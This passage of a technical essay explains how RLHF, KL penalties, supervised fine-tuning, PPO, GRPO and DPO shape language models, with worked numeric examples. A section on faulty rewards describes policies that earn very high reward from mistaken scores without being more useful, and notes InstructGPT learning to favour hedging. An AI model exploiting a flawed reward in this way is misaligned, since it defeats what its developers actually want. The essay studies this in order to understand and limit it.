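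The Bayesian reading separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it, while the usual description combines them. Training is only one way to approximate the target. For the laptop message, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves none positive. At $\beta = 0.1$ the likelihoods are then 1 for the checklist, 0.37 for the clarifying question and about 0.00005 for the rest. A program could sample replies from the reference model and keep each one with probability equal to its likelihood. It would keep about 12 replies in 100, of which 84 per cent would be checklists and 16 per cent clarifying questions. The kept replies would be exact draws from $\pi^*$. A developer could in principle inspect a target this way before any reward training. If the replies looked bad, the problem would be the target, not the training algorithm.

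The analogy is weak in its treatment of $\beta$. In ordinary statistics, a model of how the evidence arose fixes the likelihood, but here the developer chooses how strongly the evidence counts. Halving $\beta$ amounts to counting the same evidence twice. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings. They also say it does not yet explain Bai and colleagues' 2022 finding that expected reward during RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model.

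### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from the Bayesian reading. A policy in reinforcement learning is there to choose the best action, while a generative model is there to represent a whole distribution, and they think that a language model is better understood as a generative model. It is possible to keep the language of reinforcement learning by moving the penalty into the reward:

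$$r'(y) = r(y) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \log \pi_\theta(y)\big)$$

This favours replies that are likely under the reference model and unlikely under the current one. But $r'$ changes whenever the model changes, whereas a standard reward gives each reply a fixed score.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" (Korbak and colleagues, 2022) argues mainly from what it calls a double dissociation: reward maximisation without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while KL minimisation without reinforcement learning works well. Its example of the second is Generative Distributional Control (Khalifa and colleagues, 2021), which minimises the forward KL from a target much like $\pi^*$, with results comparable to those of penalised reward training. This method is not equivalent to maximising a reward, because it averages over the target and not over the model's own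 samples. Korbak and colleagues infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution. In his thesis, Korbak describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

The claim about reward maximisation without a KL term looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Many RLVR recipes omit the penalty, and Dymetman cites two 2025 papers which argue that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. In the Alignment Forum discussion, one commenter had already predicted that any method could work if it raises reward while limiting how much the model changes. Korbak replied that early stopping and limits on the size of each update are implicit KL penalties. He may be right, but his reply makes the claim harder to test, because almost any training run that stops early enough would then count as distribution matching.

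The success of Generative Distributional Control shows that reinforcement learning isn't necessary, but not that it misdescribes RLHF. Penalised reward and negative KL from $\pi^*$ differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so they rank all models identically and no experiment on that objective could favour one description over the other. The choice of description still affects what a researcher does next. Thinking in terms of rewards leads a researcher to try to improve the reward, while thinking in terms of distributions leads them to write down the target distribution and consider whether it is desirable.

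Another commenter asked whether the argument still holds for a model that acts in several steps, such as querying a search engine and reading the results. Korbak answered that the model would probably collapse onto one best action in each situation, and that this is arguably what people want from a decision-maker. Much of the argument does hold mathematically. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves that a policy's shortfall in this setting is the penalty weight times the expected sum of its KL divergences from the optimal policy at each step. There is still a target, but it is a separate distribution for each situation.

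### Whether diversity belongs in the objective

The most direct objection in that discussion was that collapse onto the best reply is often fine. One commenter argued that the optimal action is not random and that staying close to web text is a hack. On this view, if a developer wants ten different samples from ten parallel runs, the objective should include diversity explicitly. Another commenter called the KL term an optimisation hack that helps training go well.

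The laptop example supports part of this. When both replies earn the same reward, the optimum gives two checklists for every clarifying question because people wrote them in that ratio, which doesn't show what the laptop's owner needs. If the reference model gave 1,000 checklists for every clarifying question, the optimum would too. The KL penalty preserves the reference model's variety, which nobody chose for its usefulness.

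Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for a translation or a summary, where one may care only about the single best output. They say it shows how uncertain the model is and lets a program compare several samples before choosing an answer.

Fixed scores for individual replies also cannot make the reward favour diversity. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so a mixture of replies can at most tie with its best member. To favour variety, a reply's score has to depend on the other samples or on the model's own probabilities. The commenter's suggestion for repeated attempts, to reward solving the problem given that the earlier tries failed, meets this condition. It also moves away from the standard objective that Korbak and colleagues criticise, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

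Recent proposals build diversity into the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to expected reward itself and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. For the laptop message, the model would give the checklist with probability 0.53 and the clarifying question with probability 0.47. A KL penalty can then separately keep the model near the reference.

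*Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that raters prefer whichever reply an ideal model makes more probable. A fitted reward is then $\gamma$ times the logarithm of the ideal model's probability, plus a constant, where $\gamma$ sets how closely the raters' choices follow those probabilities. The ideal model exactly maximizes the expected reward plus an entropy bonus of weight $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the laptop rewards would imply probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 for the two good replies, regardless of their frequencies in web text. This result depends entirely on the assumption about raters.

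*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a target with several peaks and optimises for it directly. The researchers describe all of this as distribution matching, as Korbak does, but they choose the diversity deliberately, as the commenters wanted.

The reference model is still needed, because it may also guard against a faulty reward. One participant in the forum discussion wanted to stay close to existing data because they doubted that feedback would ever be good enough for a goal like telling the truth. How much protection this gives depends on the error. Suppose raters who know little about laptops give confident wrong advice a reward of 1.1. The penalty gives little protection here, because the reference model already produces such advice 15 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum raises that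 share to 77 per cent.

The KL penalty helps more with strange replies. Suppose a string of gibberish has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the original rewards for the other replies, a mistaken reward of 2 would give the gibberish only 0.02 per cent of the target's probability, but a mistaken reward of 3 would give it 80 per cent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a general version of this. If extreme errors in the reward are rare enough (light-tailed), loosening the penalty can bring arbitrarily large real gains. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

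## What larger models and more data do not fix

A KL penalty protects poorly against some errors in the reward, so doing without a reward would be convenient. Larger models trained on more text predict better, but around 2020 researchers did not yet know whether better prediction alone would produce a good assistant.

### The limit that scale approaches

Let $q(y)$ be any measure of a reply's quality between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the reply helps the laptop's owner and 0 if it doesn't. Pinsker's inequality, which limits the error in single probabilities, also limits how far the model's average quality can lie from the average in the data:

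$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[q(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[q(y)]\,\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}$$

More parameters and more data of the same kind shrink the right-hand side. They reduce the error in the fit but do not change the target, so the model's average quality approaches the average quality of what people wrote, which is 0.15 for the laptop message. At a forward KL of 0.02, between 5 and 25 per cent of the model's replies help. At 0.0002, the range is 14 to 16 per cent.

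Whether users gain from a larger model depends on how often the small one helped them. A small model that writes broken sentences and helps 5 per cent of the time will improve with scale until it reaches 15 per cent, but one that happens to help 25 per cent of the time will get worse. The data sets the level at which larger models settle, so larger models don't necessarily make worse assistants.

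It also holds only if the training distribution stays the same, although in practice more data often means different data. The limit of 15 per cent applies only to the message on its own, because the same message after a different opening has its own distribution of replies.

### Size against fine-tuning in early chatbots

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, believed that their model, Google's Meena, showed that developers could reach high-quality conversation by enlarging a single neural network. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained only to predict replies in 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the score was the average of the two percentages. The team trained many versions with different architectures, numbers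 of layers and lengths of training. When people chatted freely with these versions, perplexity explained 93 per cent of the variance in the score. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72 per cent, while human conversations scored 86 per cent.

We would expect this result from the limit argument. The score was meant as a proxy for human likeness, and the training data consisted of humans talking, so the test measured what the model was trained to do. The fixed test conversations were mostly small talk and left out factual questions such as how fast a cheetah is. One of Meena's sampled replies to "Why do you like the ocean?" mentions a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology. That is a good prediction of what a person might write, but it is untrue of a chatbot.

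Even Meena's results depended partly on how its replies were chosen. It scored 72 per cent by drawing 20 replies and keeping the most probable one. On the fixed conversations, this method scored about 10 points higher than drawing a single reply. Changing the sampling and adding a rule against repeating earlier turns then raised the score from 72 to 79 per cent without changing perplexity.

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) tested Google's next dialogue model for some of the qualities that Meena's score left out. They pretrained the model in three sizes on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text, and crowd workers rated its replies. A reply was safe if it broke none of a list of safety rules, and the conversations included attempts to provoke violations. Among replies that made factual claims, groundedness was the share whose claims a known source supported.

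| Model | Sensible | Specific | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 2 billion parameters | 76.6% | 46.5% | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| Pretrained, 137 billion | 80.2% | 49.8% | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 2 billion | 81.8% | 74.8% | 93.8% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuned, 137 billion | 92.3% | 79.0% | 95.2% | 73.2% |

In experiments by Thoppilan and colleagues, making the pretrained model nearly 70 times as large raised safety by 3.2 points, while fine-tuning the smallest model raised it by 9.0 points. They expected scale to do little for safety, because a pretrained model follows the distribution of its corpus, which contains both safe and unsafe text.

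"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" concludes that scale alone improves quality but improves safety and grounding less. However, groundedness rose by 12.9 points and sensibleness by only 3.6, so that conclusion holds only if we measure the distance that remained to human performance. Groundedness is also the only measure on which size beat fine-tuning, with 57.9 per cent for the large pretrained model and 53.0 for the small fine-tuned one. The paper suggests that large models can memorise more uncommon facts. The fine-tuned scores also reflect changes outside the network's parameters, because a fine-tuned LaMDA writes several candidate replies, discards those it rates as unsafe, ranks the rest, and can look up facts with a search tool.

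OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper compared the effect of model size with the effect of changing the training objective. Raters preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained on example replies and human comparisons, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The change of objective therefore mattered more to the raters than a more than hundredfold difference in size. They were judging how well a reply carried out a request, which InstructGPT was trained to do, so their preference is weak evidence about which model knew more.

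### When better prediction gives worse answers

Scale helped in all these tests, though sometimes only slightly. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for cases where scale does harm, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. A false answer is an "imitative falsehood" if it has a high likelihood under the model's training distribution. Better prediction should make such answers more common, although it should reduce errors of ignorance, such as wrong answers in multiplication.

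One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best combination of model and prompt gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a human participant.

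There are other possible explanations for the trend. "No comment" and irrelevant true statements count as truthful, so part of the small models' advantage came from answers that said very little, and the larger models were more informative. But the trend was the same in a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot avoid the question. There, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J model was 12 per cent less truthful than the one with 125 million. Lin and colleagues had also tested 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and kept only those it didn't consistently get right. That puts that model at a disadvantage but doesn't explain the decline in other families. Odd wording is probably not the cause either, because larger models did better on control questions with the same syntax and no misconception.

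Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found a similar effect in Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code. They gave it 158 programming problems and put three solved examples before each one. In one condition the example solutions were correct, and in another each had a subtle bug, such as counting one step too many. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

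If a file with some bugs tends to contain more, a good predictor should write buggier code after seeing buggy examples. Chen and colleagues also considered whether buggy examples are unfamiliar input that disrupts the model's output, but thought this unlikely to explain much, since the training data contains plenty of poor code. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code in absolute terms, even as the gap between results with clean and buggy examples widened.

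A follow-up, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), put the bug in the code that the model had to complete. Four models of 350 million to 6 billion parameters solved 41.1 to 54.9 per cent of problems on the first attempt when the partial code was clean, and 0.5 to 3.1 per cent when it contained a potential bug. With no partial code, they solved 3.9 to 9.3 per cent. These failures look less like imitation than the Codex ones. The models' usual completions often stayed the same as for clean code. In other cases, the predictions changed a great deal but still did not work around the bug.

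McKenzie and colleagues collected further cases through a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested models whose training compute ranged over five orders of magnitude and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. They attribute only one of the 11 to imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data, a task in which a model has to infer from "if P then Q" and the falsity of Q that P is false. In four others, larger models favoured familiar text over what the prompt asked for, for instance by correcting a misspelt word they had been told to repeat exactly. The other six had either an easier task that distracted from the real one or examples that were correct but misleading.

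Several of these trends later reversed. Google's largest PaLM models improved again on some of the tasks, while performance on another task first rose with size and then fell. The curves from TruthfulQA or Codex therefore may not hold for current models. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including InstructGPT and WebGPT, which scored higher but remained far below the human. They attribute the gains to the new mechanisms in each model.

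A reversal is compatible with the limit argument, because the limit for a question depends on the kind of document the question seems to come from. A predictor good enough to identify a careful quiz may give the careful answer.

### Prompts select a different distribution

The same reasoning leads to the best-known objection to the claim that scale is not enough, which is that a developer can make a good reply the likely continuation by putting text before the user's message.

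Suppose a tenth of the laptop message's occurrences are on support sites, where 80 per cent of replies help, and the rest are on forums, where about 8 per cent do. The overall share of helpful replies is still 15 per cent. The developer then adds an opening that is 50 times as common on support sites as on forums. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the text comes from a support site rise from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of 85 per cent, and the share of helpful replies rises to 69 per cent. A weaker model may have learned only that the opening is five times as common on support sites, in which case the same prompt raises the share to just 34 per cent.

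Prompts should therefore help larger models more, and Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) reported that they did. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) gave base models an instruction and as few as three fixed example exchanges. In the paper's tests, some of the prompted models matched or beat versions fine-tuned as assistants.

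The same mechanism explains the Codex result. Three buggy solutions in the prompt are evidence that the file is buggy, and a larger model uses that evidence more effectively. This helps when the context resembles good documents but makes the output worse when it resembles bad ones.

Prompting also has limits. In the two-site example, no opening can raise the share of helpful replies above 80 per cent, the share on the support sites. On TruthfulQA, the choice of prompt changed how often the largest GPT-3 model's answers were true, but not how often they were both true and informative. With the best prompt, only 21 per cent were both, so most of the true answers avoided the question. Thoppilan and colleagues gave their models a few opening turns to set a role, such as recommending music. Pretrained and fine-tuned models both kept to the role fairly well, but the fine-tuned ones were significantly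 more helpful.

Prompting shows that a base model already contains much of what an assistant needs, and that scale makes this easier to draw out. But whoever writes the prompt must know which replies are good, and so supplies by hand the kind of information that a reward would provide.

The training text has also changed. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have posted many assistant replies online, and later collections of web text include them. If a fifth of the replies to laptop messages now came from assistants, and 90 per cent of those were helpful, the share of helpful replies in the data would double from 15 to 30 per cent. A new base model that answers like an assistant may simply have approached this higher limit. The same change may partly explain Lambert's observation that base models are becoming more flexible. It also makes newer base models a weaker test of what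 scale does by itself, so the experiments of 2020 to 2022 remain useful.

### How far sharper sampling goes

A second objection concerns how replies are sampled from the model. Choosing the most probable of 20 samples raised Meena's score by about 10 points without a reward or further training. Code models gain in the same way. A version of Codex fine-tuned on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7 per cent of problems with one sample. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token from 100 raised this to 44.5 per cent.

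Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, take this idea much further. Their method draws whole replies with probability proportional to $\pi_\theta(y)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens the distribution one token at a time. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, token A is the likelier start, but the most probable text starts with token B. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 picks B 31 per cent of the time, while sampling whole texts with $\alpha = 2$ picks it 82 per cent of the time.

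They report that base models sampled this way come close to, and sometimes exceed, the results of reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. This objection to the argument about scale is hard to dismiss because the method uses only the base model's own probabilities, with no human preferences or checker.

The method works only if good answers are more probable as whole texts than bad ones. This condition plausibly holds for a mathematics problem, where correct solutions resemble one another and errors differ. It doesn't hold for the laptop message, where any sharpening makes the helpful replies rarer still. Searching harder for probable text doesn't always help either. When Adiwardana and colleagues chose from 400 samples, Meena's replies made less sense than when they chose from 20.

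This kind of selection can miss many correct programs. When the fine-tuned Codex model generated 100 samples for each problem, at least one was correct for 77.5 per cent of the problems, but the most probable sample was correct for only 44.5 per cent. For a third of the problems, the model had written a correct program that was not its most probable sample, and only running the unit tests could find it.

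### What pretraining provides

A model has coverage when good replies turn up among a manageable number of its samples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that coverage is the main thing pretraining contributes to later reward training. They start from a finding in several earlier studies that a base model with a lower loss does not always give a better model after further training.

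They define a coverage profile for each number of samples $N$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = P_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

with the probability also taken over prompts $x$. This is the share of the data's replies that the model produces at no more than one $N$th of their proper rate. Despite the name, a low value is good.

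The profile matters for best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws $N$ replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. A reply that is $N$ times too rare will usually be missing from the $N$ samples. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, for a reward of 0 or 1, the shortfall of best-of-N against a policy suited to the task is of the same order as the profile measured against that policy. The connection to reinforcement learning is less well understood.

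A perfect predictor covers all of its data. In the laptop example, a single sample helps 15 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one sample helps is 80 per cent with 10 samples and 96 per cent with 20. A model that is a poor assistant by itself is therefore an excellent starting point once there is a way to identify the good replies.

### Why the loss can predict later success poorly

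Forward KL is the average of $\log(p_{\text{data}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y))$ over the data, whereas the coverage profile is how often this quantity exceeds $\log N$. Two models with the same forward KL can therefore have very different coverage profiles.

Suppose a model draws one reply in 20 from the data distribution and otherwise produces gibberish, like the mixture Theis and colleagues described but with a different proportion. Every real reply is 20 times too rare, and the forward KL is $\log 20$, about 3.0. A second model matches 90 per cent of the data in the right proportions and gives the other tenth a total probability of about four parts in a quadrillion. Its forward KL is also about 3.0, so the two models have about the same loss on the same data. The second model is far better if only one sample is drawn. But with a reward to select among samples, the first model can recover everything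 with only about 20 times as many draws as a perfect model would need, while the second will miss a tenth of the replies at any realistic number of draws.

The KL does give a guarantee about coverage, but a weak one:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}{\log N - 1}$$

for any $N$ greater than $e$. To bring the failure rate down to $\varepsilon$, this bound asks for roughly $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon}$ samples. The KL of a whole reply usually grows with its length. A small divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and a failure rate of 10 per cent would then require about $e^{100}$ samples. If that were the true cost, best-of-N would be useless for long answers.

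A simpler example shows that the forward KL can greatly overstate how much a model fails to cover. If one kind of reply occurs once in 10,000 cases, a training set of 5,000 examples has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. If nothing else constrains the model, maximum likelihood then gives that kind of reply zero probability. This makes the forward KL infinite, even though the model fails to cover only one reply in 10,000.

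### Why coverage is learned faster

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* shows that this is more than a curiosity. Let $\hat\pi$ be the model that maximum likelihood selects from some class of models after $n$ training examples. With high probability, and up to a constant factor,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\log N} + C_{\text{coarse}}$$

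Both terms measure how rich the class of models is relative to $n$. $C_{\text{fine}}$ counts models as different even if their log-probabilities differ only slightly, and it is divided by $\log N$. $C_{\text{coarse}}$ counts them as different only if their log-probabilities differ on the scale of $\log N$, so it counts far fewer. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the reply.

The proof compares the log-likelihoods of the trained model and the true distribution on the training examples. On each example that the model fails to cover, its log-likelihood is lower by at least $\log N$. Maximum likelihood picks the model with the highest total, which is at least the true distribution's total if that distribution is in the class. A model with many failures would have to make up the difference on its other examples. But with high probability, no model in the class has a much higher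 total than the true distribution on random data. So the failures must be few, and they become fewer as $N$ grows because each one lowers the total by more.

The argument for the bound requires a limit on how much a model can gain, but not on how much it can lose on a single example, so the very large losses that inflate the KL of long texts do not weaken the bound. Maximum likelihood is called mode-covering because it heavily penalizes a model for missing what the data contains. That penalty also makes it useful as preparation for training on a reward.

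Chen, Huang and colleagues also trained models on a graph reasoning task for which they knew the true distribution. The final KL grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage did not depend on length. KL kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted better than KL whether any of the $N$ samples would be correct, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best one to use. A tournament-style selection method chose better checkpoints.

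The theorem assumes that the true distribution belongs to the model class and that training finds the exact maximum. For a simplified linear model trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes one small step per example, the paper proves that coverage can still depend on length, though rescaling the steps removes the dependence. The experiments use a synthetic task because computing the profile requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for web text.

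The most important condition is that correct replies be common enough in the data. If a tenth of the data's replies to a task are correct, and the model fails to cover a share $\varepsilon$ of the data at $N/10$ samples, then best-of-N fails on roughly $10\varepsilon$ of the cases. If only one reply in a million is correct, the same reasoning gives a failure rate of roughly $10^6\varepsilon$, which guarantees nothing useful. A larger model covers more of what people have written, but it may still miss a good reply that people hardly ever write.

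## How supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and preference losses join the two objectives

A pretrained model can produce good replies but does not favour them. Developers shift probability towards those replies by training on examples, using reinforcement learning, training on pairs of replies, or choosing among samples. All of these methods use a likelihood, but they differ in whose text it applies to and where they introduce information about quality.

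### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from prompts with example replies. A program writes each conversation as a single string in a fixed format, the chat template. Special markers show where each turn begins and ends, and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or the system message (the developer's standing instructions). The template makes a conversation look like a document, which a base model has already been trained to continue. After the marker that opens an assistant turn, the likely continuation is a reply.

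The loss, as Lambert writes it, adds up only the tokens of the reply $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model conditions on the prompt $x$, but the loss leaves out the prompt's tokens. If a conversation has 300 tokens from the system and the user and 100 from the assistant, the loss includes only the assistant's 100. These usually include the marker that closes the assistant's turn, so the model also learns when to stop.

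Apart from this restriction, SFT minimises a forward KL, as pretraining does. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) defines the SFT target as the policy of the experts who supplied the examples. Suppose those experts answer the laptop message with a checklist 60 per cent of the time, a clarifying question 35 per cent of the time and wrong advice 5 per cent of the time. A model at the SFT optimum gives all three kinds of answer at the same rates, including the wrong advice.

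Even in supervised fine-tuning, the model that best predicts held-out examples is not always the best assistant. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the models were overfitting after one pass, judged by their loss on held-out examples. Further passes still improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings, so OpenAI trained for 16 passes in total.

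SFT has another weakness in long replies. During training the model always continues an expert's text, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that a model which exactly minimises the SFT loss has guarantees that do not worsen with length. But they note that training a neural network does not reach the exact minimum, and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance.

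### RLHF, one step at a time

RLHF needs the SFT model, human comparisons, and a set of prompts without replies. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The reward model trained on these rankings predicted the choices of other labellers 69.6 per cent of the time. Labellers agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.

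Training then repeats a loop. The program draws a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT), samples a reply to each from the current model, and scores the replies with the reward model. It also charges a penalty for each token:

$$\beta \log \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the current model gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reply, and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the same token. By the chain rule, these penalties add up to $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the whole reply, and the average of this sum over sampled replies is the KL penalty. InstructGPT was trained with $\beta = 0.02$, so a token with probability 0.5 under the current model and 0.1 under the reference has a penalty of 0.032. A token's penalty is negative if the current model gives it a lower probability than the reference does. For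 example, it is $-0.014$ if those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4.

To decide whether to raise or lower a reply's probability, the program subtracts the model's average score for that prompt from the reply's score. The difference is the reply's advantage. The base model's average score for the laptop message was 0.145, so the checklist has an advantage of 0.855 and each useless reply has one of −0.145.

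OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses an additional network, the value model, to estimate the expected score. PPO also limits each update, and InstructGPT's limit was 20 per cent. Once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further does not improve the objective until the program draws new samples.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), common in training for reasoning, drops the value model. It samples several replies to the same prompt and calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two replies out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt contribute nothing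 to the model's update.

RLHF can only be as good as the reward model's scores. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers had told labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging. Results also depend on the penalty weight $\beta$. Human ratings were best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and at 2.

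PPO keeps the new model close to the current one, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that these limits increasingly conflict as the current model moves away from the reference. They tried two KL penalties, one towards the current model and one towards the reference. On a helpfulness task judged by another language model, this raised the win rate against the starting model from 80.9 to 88.4 per cent. It also produced higher reward at the same distance from the starting model. The exact optimum of the standard objective already has the highest reward possible at its distance, so ordinary PPO must have failed to reach that optimum.

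He and colleagues then turn the same goal into weighted SFT. The method samples replies from the current model and trains on them by maximum likelihood, giving more weight to replies with a higher advantage. Each round minimises a forward KL from that round's target, but its first gradient step is the same as a reinforcement learning step that uses the weights as rewards. The method therefore counts as likelihood training or reward training depending on whether we consider one round or the whole loop.

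### InstructGPT's added pretraining loss

Reward training made InstructGPT worse at several standard tests, a cost that OpenAI's researchers called an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added the original objective to the new one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

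The first average is over the model's own replies to prompts, and the second is over pretraining text. The experiments used $\gamma = 27.8$ and eight pretraining examples for every sampled reply. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Reward training | With the pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
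| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Adding the pretraining loss recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation, with little effect on labellers' preferences. It helped less when prompts contained no solved examples. With such prompts, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, the SFT model 15.79 and the model trained with the pretraining loss 15.23. So part of the decline in performance appears after SFT alone, and the pretraining loss did not remove it.

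A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. When the team raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference, the regressions remained and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty is computed only on replies to customers' prompts. Very few of those prompts resemble a reading test, so the model can lose that skill with almost no increase in the penalty.

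### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF keeps several large networks in memory and samples new replies throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model or any sampling during training.

The derivation starts from the exact optimum of penalised reward, which implies that $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels:

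$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

DPO puts the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$ and makes the raters' choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

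DPO uses the same loss that fits a reward model, but the policy itself serves as the reward model. It takes a reference model and a file of stored preference pairs and produces a policy. Lambert, who has used DPO for several open models, estimates that it achieves about 80 per cent or more of the final performance for far less cost and effort.

The weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. Suppose raters prefer the checklist to "Same problem here" and $\beta$ is 0.1.

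| Model | Checklist | "Same problem here" | All other replies | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.925 | 0.59 |

Models A and B have the same loss, although B gives the preferred reply half as often as the reference model does. B has moved the lost probability to replies outside this pair.

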